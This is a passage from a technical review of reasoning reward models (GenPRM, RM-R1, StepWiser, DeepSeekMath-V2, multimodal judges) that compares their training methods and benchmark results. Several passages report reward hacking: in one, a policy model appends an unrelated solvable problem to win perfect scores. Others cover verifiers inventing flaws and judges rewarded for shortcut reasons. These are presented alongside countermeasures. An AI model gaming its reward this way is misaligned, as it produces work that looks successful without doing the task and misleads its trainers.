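*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a way to check calculations outside the model. For each step, the reward model writes an analysis and a short program. The system runs the program and appends the output to the text, and the model then judges the step. For the last step of the pen answer, the program might calculate 87 − 18 and print 69. The model would then have that output in its input when it judges the claim that the result is 71.

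Zhao and colleagues labeled the steps from rollouts, using the ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8. On problems that the policy model solved less than 10% of the time, they ran 128 rollouts per step to avoid labeling correct steps as wrong. QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and code for each step. If its judgment disagreed with the rollout label on any step, the team discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples.

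Zhao and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions with different parts of the written output.

| Written before each verdict | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code, with its output | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from written analysis, and adding code brings only 1.7 more points. Perhaps a long analysis already repeats most of the calculations, and code does not help much if the solution is based on a misreading of the problem.

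Part of the improvement comes from averaging, because the three versions that write something average eight samples per step. With one sample, the full model scored 75.2, so writing accounts for about 15 points of its lead over the verdict-only model and averaging for another 5. The Qwen team's scalar model of the same size scored 73.5 after training on about 15 times as many examples. Reasoning seems to replace a large amount of labeled data, at least in mathematics.

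Unlike a score, the analysis can also guide revisions. Zhao and colleagues gave the critiques of rejected steps back to the policy models, which then revised their answers. After three rounds, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policy models criticized their own answers, it reached only 46.1%.

### ScalePRM: with and without written reasons

These results come mostly from tests of finding errors and choosing answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also used their reward models to train a policy model. They fine-tuned three versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first outputs only a final verdict, and the second outputs a verdict on each step and then a final verdict. The third, the only reasoning reward model of the three, also writes a rationale before each step verdict.

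The training data required neither human labels nor reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter model judged every solution 16 times, and the team took a majority vote on each step. For each solution, they then randomly picked one of the judgments that matched the majority on every step. On 788 steps that the team labeled by hand, the majority vote matched the hand labels 89% of the time, and a single judgment matched them 76% of the time.

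| Reward model's output | ProcessBench score | Policy accuracy, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Step verdicts | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Step verdicts with rationales | 65.7 | 47.4% |
| (Checker with reference answers) | | 43.9% |

Rationales made the reward model slightly worse at locating errors but better as a training reward. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, training with the final-verdict model led to 33.5% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for step verdicts and 41.1% for rationales. In the paper's final results, the gap between step verdicts and rationales on the same three benchmarks was about 3 points rather than 7, but rationales did better on all six benchmarks.

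In these runs, the policy model never received the rationale, and its reward was the final verdict, 1 or 0, after a check of the answer's format. The rationales must therefore have helped by making that verdict more accurate or harder to exploit, rather than by providing the richer feedback that Rahman and colleagues suggest. This benefit may not have shown up on ProcessBench because the benchmark requires the exact position of the first error, which the reward did not use.

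Written rationales did not prevent reward hacking. Before the team added the format check, the policy model learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. Both step-judging models, with and without rationales, gave these responses perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The final-verdict model took about 400 steps to fail in the same way.

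Surprisingly, rationales lowered the ProcessBench score here, although analysis raised it so much in GenPRM. The starting models may explain the difference. GenPRM and most versions of ThinkPRM started from models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Rahman and colleagues started from an ordinary instruction-following model, which may have learned the form of an analysis from fine-tuning on rationales without gaining much of the skill. They name reasoning models as the natural next step.

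### Writing the criteria first

Mathematical answers can be judged by whether they are correct. For a letter or a summary, the reward model also has to choose the criteria, which it can write out as a rubric. Suppose a user asks for a note of at most three sentences that declines an invitation and suggests another date. The reward model might write four criteria: the note declines clearly, has at most three sentences, suggests another date, and is polite. If all four count equally, a five-sentence note that meets the other three criteria scores 0.75.

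According to Liu and colleagues, these models differ mainly in where their criteria come from. Prometheus 2 accepts them from the user. TICK turns the instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to each request before writing its critique, and RM-R1 also generates its own rubrics. Other projects, such as OpenRubrics and RubricHub, build large collections of rubrics. Supplying the criteria lets developers change what the model rewards without retraining it. A model that only checked off supplied criteria, without writing a judgment, would still be a scalar reward model.

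A rubric also makes the score easier to audit, since a reader can see which criterion an answer failed. But the score can be no better than the rubric. If the reward model leaves out the length limit, the five-sentence note gets 3/3, and the critique may still sound convincing. Liu and colleagues cite work in which policy models exploited incomplete rubrics and mistaken judgments, so higher rubric scores did not always mean better answers.

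### The cost in tokens and time

ThinkPRM uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per analysis, so judging 16 candidates with four analyses each takes 64,000 to 320,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that a reasoning outcome model took more than a hundred times as long per answer as a scalar one.

Claims that a small reasoning model beats a large scalar one need the same scrutiny. With eight samples, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 80.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter scalar model. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If an answer has 500 tokens and each of the eight analyses has 2,000, the small model needs about three times as much computation as the large one, though it needs less memory.

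A reward model can use extra tokens to write several analyses or one longer one. Khalifa and colleagues lengthened ThinkPRM's analyses by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again", and accuracy improved. An untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, separate analyses did about as well as one longer analysis and sometimes slightly better. Because separate analyses can run at the same time, they are usually the better choice when speed matters.

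Reasoning before scoring takes more compute, but it can reduce the labeling needed for training. ThinkPRM needed about 1% as many step labels as the scalar model it was compared with. A developer who scores a few thousand answers may therefore save overall, while one who scores millions during reinforcement learning must generate the reasoning for every answer.

### The case for a quick verdict

Delay matters most for agents that operate software, where a critic may have to approve every tap before it happens. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, argue that such a critic should not reason at length, because reasoning adds tokens to every decision and because judging a tap is like the intuitive judgment of human experts. Their critic takes the screen, the task and the proposed action as input and outputs one token, "correct" or "wrong". The agent proposes eight actions, and the system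 carries out the one the critic rates most likely to be correct.

They also trained a reasoning critic by reinforcement learning and tested both with the same agent on tasks that span several phone apps.

| Critic | Critic's accuracy | Agent's success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.9% |
| Reasoning | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| One token | 83.2% | 47.8% |
| One token, after a second round of data | 83.6% | 50.2% |

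The comparison is not a fair test of reasoning because the critics differed in both training data and method. The reasoning critic was trained on 30,000 examples, on the assumption that reinforcement learning needs less data, while the first one-token critic was trained on about 270,000. Training a one-token critic on the same 30,000 examples would help separate these effects.

The labels may also favor quick judgment. An action counts as correct only if it matches the one recorded in the dataset. Tapping a Back icon can count as wrong if the recorded action was pressing the phone's own Back button, even when both lead to the same screen. A critic can learn such conventions from many examples, but not by reasoning about the task.

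The argument about speed is plausible, but the paper's timings cover only the one-token critic. Proposing and judging one action took 1.5 seconds, and eight actions took 3.3 seconds. Wang, Fu and colleagues say the agent accounts for most of the time, but with eight actions the critic took 2.0 of the 3.3 seconds. A critic that wrote hundreds of tokens about each action could therefore make the agent noticeably slower.

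A system can use different critics for different actions. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's advantage came mainly from harder problems. For systems with heavy traffic, Liu and colleagues suggest cascades, in which a model that needs little compute handles most cases. A phone agent could let a one-token critic approve ordinary taps and use a reasoning critic when the scores are low or when an action, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone.

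## Training the reward model itself by reinforcement learning

ThinkPRM, GenPRM and the models in *Generative Verifiers* learned to reason by imitating analyses that another model had written. With reinforcement learning, the reward model learns by trial and error instead. It samples several judgments of the same answer, each with an analysis followed by a verdict, and a GRPO update reinforces the whole judgment when the verdict matches the known label.

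If $j$ is a judgment, $\hat{l}$ its verdict and $l$ the label, a common version of the reward and the training objective is

$$R(j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(j)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(r_\theta \,\|\, r_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term penalizes the reward model $r_\theta$ for drifting away from its starting point, $r_{\text{ref}}$.

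The method also works for tasks where no program can judge the answers themselves, such as comparing two letters, because the program only has to check whether the reward model picked the letter that people preferred. Many of these models therefore read two answers together and pick the better one.

### RM-R1: imitation first, then reinforcement learning

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained outcome reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first trained the versions that started from ordinary instruction-following models to imitate about 8,700 analyses by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, which were given the preferred response and asked to justify it. They then trained these versions with GRPO on public sets of comparisons covering chat, code and mathematics, using the +1/−1 reward above. An extra reward for correct formatting made no significant difference.

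The instructions tell RM-R1 to classify each question first. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria and judges both responses against them. For a reasoning question, it first solves the problem itself, so it would work out that 69 pens are left before comparing the two responses.

The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better response.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
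|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, scalar, 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen 32B, supervised on verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from the same Qwen model | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The scalar model still scores highest on RewardBench. RM-R1's advantage over it comes mostly from RM-Bench, where the version that started from a reasoning model scored 91.8% on mathematics, compared with 73% for the best earlier model. The fairest comparison is between the models in the third and fourth rows, which share a starting model and training data. Reasoning and reinforcement learning together added 3.8 points on average, but only 0.5 on RewardBench.

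On RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone raised the score of Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 89.5. Adding instructions about criteria and question types raised it to 90.8, and having the model imitate analyses before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4. These figures show a smaller role for imitation than their conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient suggests. Imitation seems more important on the average of all three benchmarks, where a model that only imitated analyses scored 79.2 and reinforcement learning added two points.

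Imitation also made training more stable. When a 14-billion-parameter model went straight to reinforcement learning, its judgments grew longer as it learned to reason, but its reward fell sharply near the end of training. After a first stage of imitation, the reward rose smoothly.

### Reward Reasoning Model: no example judgments

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the imitation stage. Its models, called RRMs, start from Qwen models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason, but not to judge. The training set has about 420,000 pairs of answers. Some have preference labels from existing datasets or GPT-4o, and in 180,000, a rule-based checker marked one answer correct and the other incorrect. The reward is again +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

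The paper includes a useful control, a judge that has the same starting model and training data but names the better response without reasoning. These are the RewardBench results for the models with 32 billion parameters.

| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 |

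Written reasoning helped the model a lot on tasks that required working something out but made it worse on chat, so the overall gain was small. A developer who mainly needs to judge conversation would get little benefit from the extra computation.

A reward model that compares two answers at a time needs a procedure for choosing among many. A knockout tournament among 32 candidates takes 31 comparisons. Comparing every pair takes 496, and the results can be turned into Elo ratings, as in chess. On MATH problems with eight candidates, choosing by Elo rating scored only 0.3 points higher than the tournament.

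In a tournament among 32 candidate answers, the larger RRM picked a correct one for 89.8% of MATH problems, compared with 56.3% for a scalar model from the Skywork series. The Skywork model was trained on general preferences, while the larger RRM was also trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. But the 7-billion-parameter RRM reached 82.0% without training on those pairs, so much of the lead probably comes from the starting model's skill at mathematics.

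*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested RM-R1 and RRM on seven other sets of comparisons, with less favorable results. With 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 and RRM averaged 57.6% and 58.9%, while three scalar models with 8 billion averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%. With 32 billion, RM-R1 and RRM reached 70.4% and 70.1%, close to the 71.8% of the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Small reasoning judges therefore look like a poor choice for general preferences, although reasoning judges improve quickly with size.

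### Other ways to reward a verdict

One version of the model in *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rates a pair of responses from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response is better and the size shows by how much. The model earns a reward of 1 for matching the label exactly and 0.5 for getting only the sign right. For the imitation stage, the researchers sampled several analyses of each pair and kept the longest one with the correct verdict. Khalifa and colleagues found that incorrect judgments often ran longest, but Think-RM discards incorrect verdicts before choosing by length and relies on reinforcement learning to remove the padding. With 6,000 training examples, Think-RM beat a scalar model by 8% on RM-Bench.

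*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses position bias, the tendency of a judge to change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Its consistency reward is 1 only if the model picks the better response in both orders. A judge that always picks the first response is right half the time but never earns this reward.

J1's 22,000 training pairs need no human labels. For chat prompts, a language model distorted the instruction and answered the distorted version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original instruction. For mathematics, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse outputs instead of sampling new ones throughout training. On the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, the 70-billion-parameter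 version of J1 scored 69.6, compared with 67.9 for EvalPlanner at the same size. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.8 and EvalPlanner 54.1.

On the same benchmark, Whitehouse and colleagues list a score of 62.2 for DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles before its critique. It was trained on 1.27 million supervised examples and then on 237,000 examples with reinforcement learning. Sampling 32 judgments and using another model to help combine them raised the score to 65.2. A scalar model of the same size from the same DeepSeek project scored 67.5, so reinforcement learning on written judgments does not guarantee an advantage.

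*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) later applied the two-stage training to a reward model for AI agents, using 28,000 examples for imitation and 90,000 for reinforcement learning. The model reads a record of an agent's actions, reasons about it, and writes a short critique and a score.

### StepWiser: a reward for judging each step

StepWiser, by Xiong and colleagues, applied the recipe to single steps, using the solution chunks and rollout labels described earlier. It used only problems for which the policy model's first 16 answers included both right and wrong ones, since rollouts reveal little about problems the model always or never solves.

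They tried three labeling rules: "any success", the ratio of the current success rate to the previous one, and the success rate combined with a measure of progress. The progress measure assumes a prover that gets four attempts.

During training, the judge receives the problem, the earlier chunks and one new chunk. It writes an analysis that ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It samples four judgments for each chunk, and each one that matches the rollout label earns a reward of 1. Training the 7-billion-parameter judge took about five days on eight A100 GPUs, in addition to the two weeks for labeling.

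The most informative experiment varies reasoning and reinforcement learning separately. These ProcessBench scores all use the ratio labels.

| Judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Written analysis, supervised | 23.1 | not reported |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

For the smaller model, nearly all of the gain comes from reinforcement learning. Adding a written analysis lowered its score by a point under supervised training and raised it by about two under reinforcement learning. For the larger model, reinforcement learning alone added 12.2 points, and the analysis added another 12.6. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater reasoning ability, which it can use when writing an analysis.

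Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all of the 12.2-point gain. The supervised judge was trained on whole solutions with a verdict after each chunk, while the other judges were trained on one new chunk at a time, with equal numbers of good and bad labels. The paper's appendix also gives the supervised 7-billion-parameter judge a score of 38.7 instead of 35.7, which would reduce the gain to 9.2 points.

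Because that score is missing, it is unclear whether the larger model could have learned to reason well from examples alone. GenPRM learned this way and scored well above StepWiser's best single-judgment score of 61.9, but it started from a reasoning model and was trained to imitate a stronger one. Reinforcement learning may be most useful when no stronger model can supply good examples.

Dividing solutions into coherent chunks instead of splitting them at blank lines also mattered more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and "any success" labels, chunking raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1 under reinforcement learning, while the supervised judge scored about the same either way. The labels of fragmentary steps may mostly reflect chance.

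StepWiser leads the supervised scalar judge by about 25 points on ProcessBench, but by only two points in a test of how much each judge helps a model solve problems. In that test, the policy model wrote a solution chunk by chunk and rewrote any chunk the judge rejected, up to five times. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was 57.4% without a judge, 61.3% with the scalar judge and 63.3% with StepWiser.

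### RL Tango: step judgments without step labels

*RL Tango* (2025) avoids the two weeks of rollouts. Its verifier writes a judgment of each step and then an overall verdict, but its reward depends only on the verdict and the format. Judging the steps well should lead to better verdicts. However, the verifier could instead solve the problem itself, compare final answers and fill in the step judgments carelessly.

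RL Tango's verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for the best StepWiser model of the same size. Xiong and colleagues take this as strong evidence for step labels, but the two projects differ in other ways. RL Tango's verifier started from a base model and StepWiser from an instruction-tuned one. After a 40-step warm-up, RL Tango updated its verifier once for every three updates of the policy model, for a total of fewer than 150 updates, compared with 800 for StepWiser's judge.

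Fan and colleagues' result also suggests that the reward is not the only cause. Their model, too, was trained only on labels for whole answers and scored far higher, but it was already good at finding errors before training. *RL Tango* includes a small test of the same idea, in which a model joins the last letters of several words and a program can compute every correct step. The verifier's step judgments improved during training even though its reward depended only on its final verdicts.

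The verifier and the policy model train together, so the verifier keeps receiving new kinds of answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, the policy model averaged 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for plain GRPO. When the team froze the verifier in the letter task, the policy model performed worse than one trained without any verifier, because inaccurate step judgments had misdirected its training early on.

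### How training goes wrong

Unbalanced labels can teach a judge to give the same verdict every time. With StepWiser's smaller model, the "any success" rule labeled 70.2% of chunks as good, so a judge that always wrote "Positive" would earn the reward 70% of the time. The team therefore discarded chunks labeled good at random until both labels were equally common.

Without this balancing, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 47.9 on ProcessBench instead of 60.5, even though only slightly more than half of the ratio labels were positive. On the olympiad problems, it accepted more of the error-free solutions (65.8% instead of 48.2%) but located far fewer of the errors (29.8% instead of 57.2%).

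RL Tango had the opposite problem. Its policy model got most problems wrong at first, so the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. To correct this, RL Tango weights judgments of correct and incorrect answers in inverse proportion to the square root of each kind's frequency. If 20 answers in a batch are correct and 80 are incorrect, each judgment of a correct answer counts twice as much as a judgment of an incorrect one. This reduces the imbalance in total weight from 4:1 to 2:1.

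Training can also stop because the judgments become too similar. If all four of StepWiser's judgments of a chunk reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero. This happens often because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that picks the right verdict with probability $q$ gives the same verdict all four times with probability $q^4 + (1-q)^4$, which is 12.5% for $q = 0.5$ but 66% for $q = 0.9$.

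Some of this is harmless, since a judge that is reliably right about a chunk has little left to learn from it. But the judge can become just as consistent on chunks it gets wrong. In early runs, Xiong and colleagues saw progress stall after about 200 updates. They adopted a change from *DAPO* that raises the upper clipping limit, so training rewards increases in an output's probability up to 1.28 times its old value instead of 1.2 times. Unusual judgments that succeed can then become common faster. Training went better with this change, but they expect more advanced methods could help further.

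### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a correct verdict gets the same reward whether it came from sound analysis or a lucky guess. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two responses about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but because it is better organized, and it says both are factually correct. The human annotator preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

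An example in the RM-R1 paper has a similar problem. In comparing two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the model gave accuracy the highest weight and correctly preferred the second. One of its reasons was that the first answer listed vision loss, which its output described as untypical, even though vision loss is a known complication of the disease.

Wang and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing the models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Among critiques that reached a correct verdict, they counted 44.2% as flawed for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH problems, by contrast, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

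These shares are probably too high. A language model extracted the main arguments from each pair of critiques and measured their overlap, so a valid reason that the annotator didn't mention could count as a flaw. The team checked the method on only 49 examples, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it agreed with the hand labels on 45.

Lucky guesses add noise to training, but they don't necessarily prevent the model from learning. A guess between two verdicts is right only half the time, so sound analyses still receive more reward on average, and training reinforces them.

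A shortcut is more dangerous when it usually works. If the better-organized response is also the preferred one in most training pairs, a judge can get a high reward by comparing only organization. It will then wrongly favor well-organized responses that contain false claims, and a policy model trained against it would learn to write them.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus when the verdict is right and the critique's main arguments match those in a human critique. Most datasets have no human critiques, so a second, scalar model learns to predict the bonus from examples that have them. They keep updating this model during training because the judge's critiques change. Giving the bonus only on data with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus.

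For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the bonus raised average accuracy on the seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the judges chose among eight programs for each task in the coding benchmark HumanEval+. The judge trained with the bonus picked a correct program 86.0% of the time. The judge trained only on verdicts did so 75.0% of the time, which is worse than the 77.1% achieved by generating a single program and using no judge.

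### Checking the verifier's objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second model to check the verifier's reasons for its scores. The verifier reads a mathematical proof without a reference solution, lists its flaws and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw. Its reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the experts' score, provided its output follows the required format. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by guessing the score correctly and inventing a flaw.

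To prevent this, experts rated some of the verifier's analyses on the same three-level scale, and the team trained a meta-verifier by reinforcement learning to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then becomes a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

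The table works through three invented analyses of a proof that experts scored 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the score | Meta-verifier's rating | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the real flaw, calls it fatal, gives 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' bonus, under which a right verdict with a bad reason still earns 1.

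The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the increase could be reward hacking, because the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be better evidence of their quality.

Models are also less reliable at checking another model's reasons without special training. On Wang and colleagues' 49 examples, with no human critique for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 critiques correctly and GPT-5 mini judged 24. Shao and colleagues had expert ratings to train on, and a claimed gap in a proof is easier to check than a claim that one letter is more comforting than another.

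Accurate objections help even when they don't improve the scores, because the proof-writing model uses them to revise its work. They also allow automatic labeling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier checks every one that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass the check, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw passes, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

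The proof-writing model, trained with the verifier as its reward model, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model used a great deal of computation to search for and check proofs, and human experts graded the results. The results show that a verifier trained by reinforcement learning can support strong proof writing, but without a comparison to a verifier trained on scores alone, it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

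## Judging whole answers when images are involved

Most of the reward models described so far read only text. Suppose the pen problem shows the boxes in a photograph instead of stating how many there are. The photograph shows 7 boxes, but the policy model counts 8 and writes 8 × 12 = 96; 96 + 3 = 99; 99 − 18 = 81. Every calculation is correct, so a text-only reward model cannot find the mistake. A vision-language reward model can, but only if it counts the boxes correctly. If its analysis begins with "the photograph shows 8 boxes", the rest of its reasoning will probably support the wrong answer.

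Reward models that take images do two jobs. Some judge text answers about an image, which is the case discussed here. Common faults in these answers are misreading the image and hallucinating things that are not in it. Other reward models judge whether an image or video that a model generated follows its prompt and looks good. Questions about an image often have a correct answer, while ratings of generated images and videos depend mostly on what people prefer.

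Some general-purpose models are poor at noticing hallucinations. VL-RewardBench, a set of about 1,250 pairs of text answers about images, has a hallucination category. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracies in this category of 32.8% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The test procedure may explain part of these low scores. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), an 11-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.6% on VL-RewardBench when it scored the two answers in each pair separately, compared with about 38% in earlier publications.

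Judges can also overrate responses that include images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on visual reasoning problems where some responses included sketches or edited images. The judges agreed with people 27.7 to 49.3 percentage points more often when people preferred the response with images than when they preferred the one with only text.

### Early scalar models

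The first widely used reward models for generated images, ImageReward and PickScore (both 2023), output a score but no text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts, and PickScore on users' choices between generated images. PickScore builds on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption.

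These models can still do well at the job they were trained for. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that PickScore picked the better of two generated images 69.6% of the time, the same as GPT-4o. On text answers about images, it was right only 53.5% of the time, close to guessing. Images from newer generators are harder for these models to judge. On the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which uses recent generators and leaves out easy pairs, ImageReward scored 54.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%.

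Later scalar models start from a full vision-language model, so they can also read text answers. One of them, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), has 7 billion parameters and scored 65.8% on VL-RewardBench.

### UnifiedReward-Think: learning from its own correct verdicts

UnifiedReward does both jobs for images and video, but it judges directly or after a brief explanation. Wang, Li and colleagues turned it into a reasoning reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, in three stages.

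In the first stage, the team trained the model to imitate about 5,000 analyses in which GPT-4o compared two generated images and reached the correct verdict. In the second, the model generated its own analyses of roughly 100,000 other comparisons, covering both jobs, and the team fine-tuned it on the analyses with correct verdicts. In the third, the team used GRPO to train the model on the comparisons it had judged incorrectly. The model generated eight judgments of each comparison, and each judgment received a reward of 1 for the right format and another 1 for the right verdict.

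Saving the failures for GRPO avoids wasting computation on comparisons that the model already judges correctly every time, but it also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the model picks the truly better response 80% of the time. Its choice then conflicts with 20% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, so about 17% of the comparisons left for GRPO have wrong labels.

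The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench after each stage. The last column averages three categories: hallucination, reasoning and general questions.

| Model | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| After training on its own correct analyses | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| After GRPO | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
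| UnifiedReward with GRPO only, no written reasoning | 59.1 | 65.5 | 67.4 |

Most of the improvement came from spotting hallucinations, and accuracy on reasoning questions barely changed. Perhaps writing an analysis makes the model compare each claim with the picture, but doesn't make it much better at solving problems. Wang, Li and colleagues say GRPO produced the largest gains, but the second stage added slightly more to the average (3.3 points against 3.0) and more on all three of their tests with generated images and video. The model in the last row skipped the second stage, so its low score doesn't show how much written reasoning matters during GRPO.

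When the trained model gave its verdict without first writing an analysis, its average score fell only from 72.3 to 71.3. A developer could therefore train the model to reason and then run it without reasoning, which would take much less computation.

UnifiedReward-Think rates each response on several aspects and adds up the ratings to reach its verdict. The team argues that a correct verdict therefore implies sound reasoning. The verdict does follow from the ratings, but the ratings can still be based on a misreading of the image.

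### R1-Reward: keeping the training stable

R1-Reward judges text answers about images. It was trained on 200,000 pairs of answers, about 106,000 of which people labeled. GPT-4o wrote an analysis of each pair, with up to three attempts to reach the correct verdict. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then learned to imitate these analyses. Reinforcement learning used only the pairs that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly on its first attempt.

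Zhang, Lu and colleagues began with Reinforce++, a method similar to GRPO that compares each judgment with the whole batch instead of with other judgments of the same pair. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the model wrote garbled text up to the length limit. They identified two numerical causes and modified the algorithm to address them, calling the new version StableReinforce.

One cause was the ordinary clipping rule, which doesn't limit the loss when a token with a negative advantage has become much more probable. If the log-probability of such a token rises from −10 to −0.1, the token becomes $e^{9.9} \approx 19{,}930$ times as probable. With an advantage of −1, it contributes a loss of 19,930, while a typical token contributes about 1. StableReinforce restricts the ratio of new to old probability to between 0.001 and 1,000 before computing the loss, so tokens with ratios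 outside that range have no effect on the update.

The other cause was the normalization of advantages. If 255 judgments in a batch earn 1 and one earns 0, the wrong judgment gets an advantage of about −16. StableReinforce sets every advantage beyond three standard deviations to zero:

$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } |A| \le 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The drawback of this filter is that it removes all the judge's mistakes once the judge is right more than 90% of the time, so training only reinforces correct judgments. With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share $q$ of the judgments is wrong, each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is below −3 whenever $q$ is below 10%. Using difficult pairs makes such a low error rate less likely.

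A different problem was that the written analysis and the verdict could disagree. The model might argue that response 2 was better and then answer "1". If the label happened to be 1, training rewarded the contradiction. The team had a second Qwen model check whether the verdict followed from the analysis, and included the result in the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\, R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\, R_{\text{format}}.$$

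| Judgment, in the correct format | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict that follows from the analysis | 2.0 |
| Right verdict that contradicts the analysis | 1.5 |
| Wrong verdict that follows from the analysis | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict that contradicts the analysis | 0.5 |

Because the formula multiplies the consistency reward by the result, a wrong verdict earns no reward for being consistent. If the consistency reward were added instead, the third judgment would earn 1.0, and the model could be rewarded for a consistent but wrong verdict. The consistency check doesn't establish that the analysis is true, so a judge that miscounts the boxes but still picks the better answer earns the full 2.0. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by contrast, checks whether the flaws an analysis reports actually exist.

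The next table compares versions with the same starting model and the same 200,000 pairs, using overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 56.4% |
| Critique first, then a scalar score | 60.8% |
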